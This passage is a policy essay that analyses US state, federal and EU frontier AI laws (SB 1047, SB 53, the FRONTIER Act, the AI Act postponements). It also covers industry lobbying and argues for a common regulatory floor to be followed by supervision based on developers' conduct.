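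*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act too early may entrench policies that don't work, but waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report presents California's SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the law lets companies design their own precautions but makes them disclose information that the state can use for later laws. Some of the report's contributors have a stake in the issue. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, which supported SB 53, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.

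The dilemma affects some ways of sorting developers much more than others. A legislature can sort them by revenue or training compute using numbers the companies already have. Sorting by capability requires reliable tests, and sorting by conduct requires a record of reports and audits that mostly doesn't exist yet. So the evidence claim is a fairly good objection to starting with conduct-based treatment, but a poor objection to the size and compute thresholds in the American laws.

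### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

California is a good test of the evidence claim because its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one frontier bill in September 2024 and signed another a year later. The vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers.

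In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), Newsom argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" by covering only the largest and most expensive models, since smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. He agreed that California couldn't wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted a law based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading.

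Taken at face value, Newsom's veto message supports the evidence claim, but the law he signed in September 2025 has the same fault he criticised in the earlier bill. SB 53 sorts developers by training compute and revenue, regardless of where their models are deployed, and leaves out small specialised models. If this way of sorting developers had been his main reason for the veto, he would have had about as much reason to veto SB 53.

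The duties had changed far more. SB 53 doesn't ban any release, require a shutdown capability or create a board. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports that startups and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. Newsom told a technology conference that month that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry". The burden of the duties, and the opposition to them, explain the veto better than the way the bill sorted developers.

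The demand for evidence did take up part of the following year. After the veto, Newsom convened a group to write the report by Bommasani and colleagues, which was finished in June 2025. The time wasn't wasted, because SB 53 adopted the report's "trust but verify" approach. But the law's final thresholds still didn't measure risk in the way Newsom had demanded in his veto message.

### How SB 53 shrank

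SB 53 became much weaker in its last two months in the legislature. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the cuts and says they were meant "to address opposition concerns".

| Provision | Before the cuts | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
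| Changes to who is covered | By the attorney general | By the legislature, on a department's advice |
| Theft of model weights | Reportable in every case | Reportable only if it causes death or injury |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Includes contractors | Excludes contractors |

A lack of evidence about which developers are dangerous explains almost none of this. The committee had chosen 2030 for the audits because the AI auditing industry was still young, which was a reason to delay audits but not to drop them. Illinois has since decided that audits can start in 2028. Two trade groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, and three more wanted amendments.

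Sorting developers may even have helped the bill pass. The committee added the revenue threshold in July to avoid overburdening smaller startups, and the later increase to $500 million was one of the concessions to opponents. The drawback was that fewer companies would have to publish safety frameworks and nobody would audit them, so the state would learn less about their conduct.

### What Europe postponed

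The EU's AI Act allows a useful comparison because it sets some duties by use and others by model. The EU postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028. The EU did not change the dates for general-purpose models, and enforcement of those duties starts in August 2026.

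The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025 as planned, even though they are heavier for models with systemic risk, so sorting by risk isn't enough to cause a delay. Lobbying doesn't explain well why other rules were delayed and these weren't. In July 2025 dozens of European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, had asked the Commission to pause the whole Act for two years.

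Missing standards explain more of the delay. Developers of general-purpose models had the Code of Practice, which came out a few weeks before their duties began, but companies with high-risk systems were still waiting for technical standards from Europe's standards bodies. The Commission gave the wait for standards as its main reason for the delay.

The evidence claim is partly right about Europe, though. The Commission also missed its February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk. Classifying systems by use was harder to put into practice than classifying them by training compute, because someone has to judge whether a hiring tool merely sorts paperwork or influences who gets the job, while a compute threshold only requires a number. Neither method, however, required proof that a particular company was dangerous.

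Colorado's AI Act of 2024 also set duties for high-risk uses. xAI and the Justice Department sued, and the state replaced the law in May 2026 before any court had ruled. The new version mainly requires companies to notify people, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The privacy group EPIC complains that the change removed important testing requirements. Legal and political pressure seems to have mattered more here than any lack of evidence.

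### Why the federal bills stalled

The uniformity claim is hard to test in Congress because "uniform" can mean the same rules in every state or the same duties for every developer. Most of the fight is about the first, which is compatible with giving developers different duties. The FRONTIER Act, the main House bill, would set national standards with requirements that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, said it recognised that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". There is little sign that disagreement over differentiated duties is holding up Congress.

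It has been stuck for much longer on whether to override state laws:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- A second attempt, through that year's defence bill, also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).
- In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
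- In June 2026 the Great American AI Act draft proposed a three-year freeze on state laws about how developers build models. Within two weeks, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states had signed a letter against it.
- In July the FRONTIER Act proposed to stop states from adding duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting.
- In November Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, outlined a version that would let stronger state laws stand.

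Supporters of a single standard have a reasonable case. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a warning from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, that states may define AI products differently and that conflicting requirements weigh most on small businesses. His group estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. But Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions, and that some $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate also concerns state AI laws in general. States enacted 131 of these in 2025, and very few were frontier safety laws, so the estimate is weak evidence of what the rules at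 issue here would cost.

The push for a single standard has also stopped at least one state from acting. Utah's HB 286 used California's thresholds and would have required safety plans and incident reports. It passed a House committee without dissent in early 2026, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill differed from California's law in also having rules for chatbots that children use, but its duties for frontier developers would have added little to any patchwork of state rules, and blocking them did not bring a national rule closer.

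Ordinary procedure slowed Congress too. The FRONTIER Act went to a different committee from the one handling most of the original package, and in September its Republican author, Jay Obernolte, was still hoping for a hearing in November. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo and 106 other Democrats asked the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards. Liccardo thinks Congress is repeating the mistake it made with social media, when it waited for documented harm before acting.

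### Waiting for China

The argument Liccardo hears against safety rules is competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin used it in June to support the federal draft, warning against "falling behind China through a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

How much a country loses by regulating first depends on what it requires of developers. A long pause could let a foreign rival take the lead, so a government has some reason to seek agreement before requiring one. Reporting an incident within 72 hours hardly slows a developer. Testing before release falls between the two, depending on how long the tests take. California, New York, Illinois and the EU all passed frontier rules without waiting for China. The uniformity claim is right that waiting for identical rules abroad would cause a long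 delay, but governments can require reports and audits without waiting for them.

### Anthropic's and OpenAI's state strategies

Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape the New York and Illinois laws before they passed. Rebecca Kern, a policy journalist quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), thinks a federal bill based on those laws would meet less industry resistance for that reason. The companies' influence didn't always cause delay, although it may have made the laws easier to comply with.

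OpenAI promotes "reverse federalism", its plan for Congress to adopt the state laws. Its president helps fund a super PAC, a political spending group, that wants Congress to override state AI laws, according to Stan's *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026). His donations aren't company policy, but they support a different route to a single standard from the one OpenAI describes.

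*Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked Congress in June not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. Anthropic has also split from OpenAI and Google over a Massachusetts proposal that would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

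Anthropic's own federal draft, which leaked in October, seemed to suggest the opposite. Thezvi, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, describes it as similar to the FRONTIER Act but with a broader override of state laws and weaker enforcement. He accuses the company of trying to trade away state laws while Republicans still controlled Congress. Charlie Bullock, who had praised the earlier House draft, called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns. He added that someone who feared abuse by the executive branch might sensibly weaken those two powers, and after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that fear isn't far-fetched.

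Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the company still wants Congress to override state safety laws only in return for a very strong federal standard. He promised to revise the draft so that states would clearly keep a role in areas such as standards for evaluators, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. His answer is consistent with the June request, but the leaked text was harder to reconcile with that request because it would have overridden more state law than the FRONTIER Act while giving federal officials less power.

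Both companies' strategies make the override a bargaining chip, which gives lawmakers who expect better terms a reason to wait, though neither strategy has delayed a federal law by itself. Kern thinks Democrats may push for stronger safeguards in 2027 instead of accepting the concessions they negotiated in the current Congress.

### When followers catch up

People with opposite aims rely on the catch-up claim. Newsom used a version of it, a warning about smaller models, to justify vetoing a bill. Dario Amodei uses it to argue for testing every sufficiently capable model, while David Sacks' warning about China supports lighter rules for American companies.

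To see how these conclusions differ, suppose developer A's model reaches a dangerous capability in month 6, and developer C publishes open weights with the same capability in month 12. This six-month gap is within the range of recent estimates.

| Law | A's model | C's model |
|---|---|---|
| Covers leaders from month 0 | Tested before release | Public from month 12, untested |
| Covers everyone, but only from month 18 | Untested from month 6 to month 18 | Public from month 12, untested |
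| Covers leaders from month 0 and everyone from month 10 | Tested before release | Tested before release |

The catch-up claim is correct about a law that covers only the leaders, which delays the danger by six months. But waiting for complete coverage is worse, because a law that takes effect in month 18 gives up those six months and still can't recall C's weights. The best result comes from starting with the leaders and extending the law before the first follower catches up.

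The FRONTIER Act's ordinary duties begin at 10^26 operations, so they wouldn't apply to C. Officials who find the capability in A's model in month 6 have six months to bring C under the law, and a legislature will rarely act that fast. The first statute should therefore let the regulator extend testing to any developer whose model is likely to have a capability that officials have already found in another developer's model. If C is abroad, even a wider law may not stop it from publishing.

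### A common floor first, then supervision by conduct

The main reply to the charge of delay is that legislators can enact the common floor now and add conduct-based supervision as the evidence arrives. Officials can apply the floor before they know whether A is more careful than B. It makes both developers test, report and admit auditors, which produces the records officials need to compare them. Ziosi and her co-authors similarly describe SB 53 as a first step that shouldn't be the last.

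Several of the dates are already in law. The others below are one possible schedule.

| Date | Event | Status |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | California's reporting duties begin | In force |
| January 2027 | New York's and Illinois' laws take effect; California's first summaries of incident and whistleblower reports are due | Enacted |
| During 2027 | Congress passes the common floor, with a starting date for conduct-based supervision | Possible |
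| January 2028 | Annual audits begin in Illinois | Enacted |
| January 2029 | California's registry of AI auditors must be open | Enacted |
| July 2029 | Regulators begin to set audit intervals by record | Possible |

By July 2029 regulators could have more than two years of incident reports and at least one audit of each large developer. They needn't wait that long to use some conduct-based measures. A higher fine for a second violation requires only proof of the first, and if a developer misleads an auditor, officials have good reason to send another immediately.

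### What could stop the second step

SB 53 requires California to anonymise and combine incident reports before sending them to the legislature, so the first summaries won't identify the careless developers. Lawmakers may learn that there were fourteen incidents, but not that developer B had ten of them. The state office that receives the reports will know, but it has no general power to inspect B more often. A federal law should give the full reports to whoever decides on inspections.

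There may also be too few reports to compare developers. In the earlier example, A had four incidents a year and B had ten. If the narrow definition left after the cuts to SB 53 covers only one incident in ten, A will average 0.4 reports a year and B one. B then has about a 50 per cent chance of filing no more reports than A in a given year, and a 26 per cent chance over three years. With all incidents reported, the chance in a single year was about 7 per cent. The concessions that helped SB 53 pass have thus made conduct-based supervision harder to add.

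Congress could also stop the states from going further. The FRONTIER Act as introduced might prevent a state from auditing B every three months, because audits are one of the three areas in which the bill bars new state obligations. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's bill, objects that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Trahan's revision would avoid this problem.

A weak minimum standard might also become permanent. ARI thinks SB 53 is too weak to be a federal standard because it doesn't require any mitigation. If Congress copied it and no disaster followed, companies could say that the law was working and that stricter supervision was unnecessary. Demands for evidence would then delay a stricter law, as they delayed the first one.

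Writing the second step into the first law would help, but legislators can still remove or postpone its starting date. California removed audits due to start in 2030 before SB 53 passed, and the EU postponed duties it had already enacted. Europe's experience suggests that the starting date shouldn't depend on another body finishing its standards. Lawmakers could instead write default grounds for more frequent audits into the statute, which would apply until the regulator published better ones.

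The federal part of the schedule may well be delayed. None of the three speakers on the Washington panel that Keith covered in December 2026 was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. If it doesn't, the state reports and the Illinois audits will still come, unless Congress or a court blocks them.
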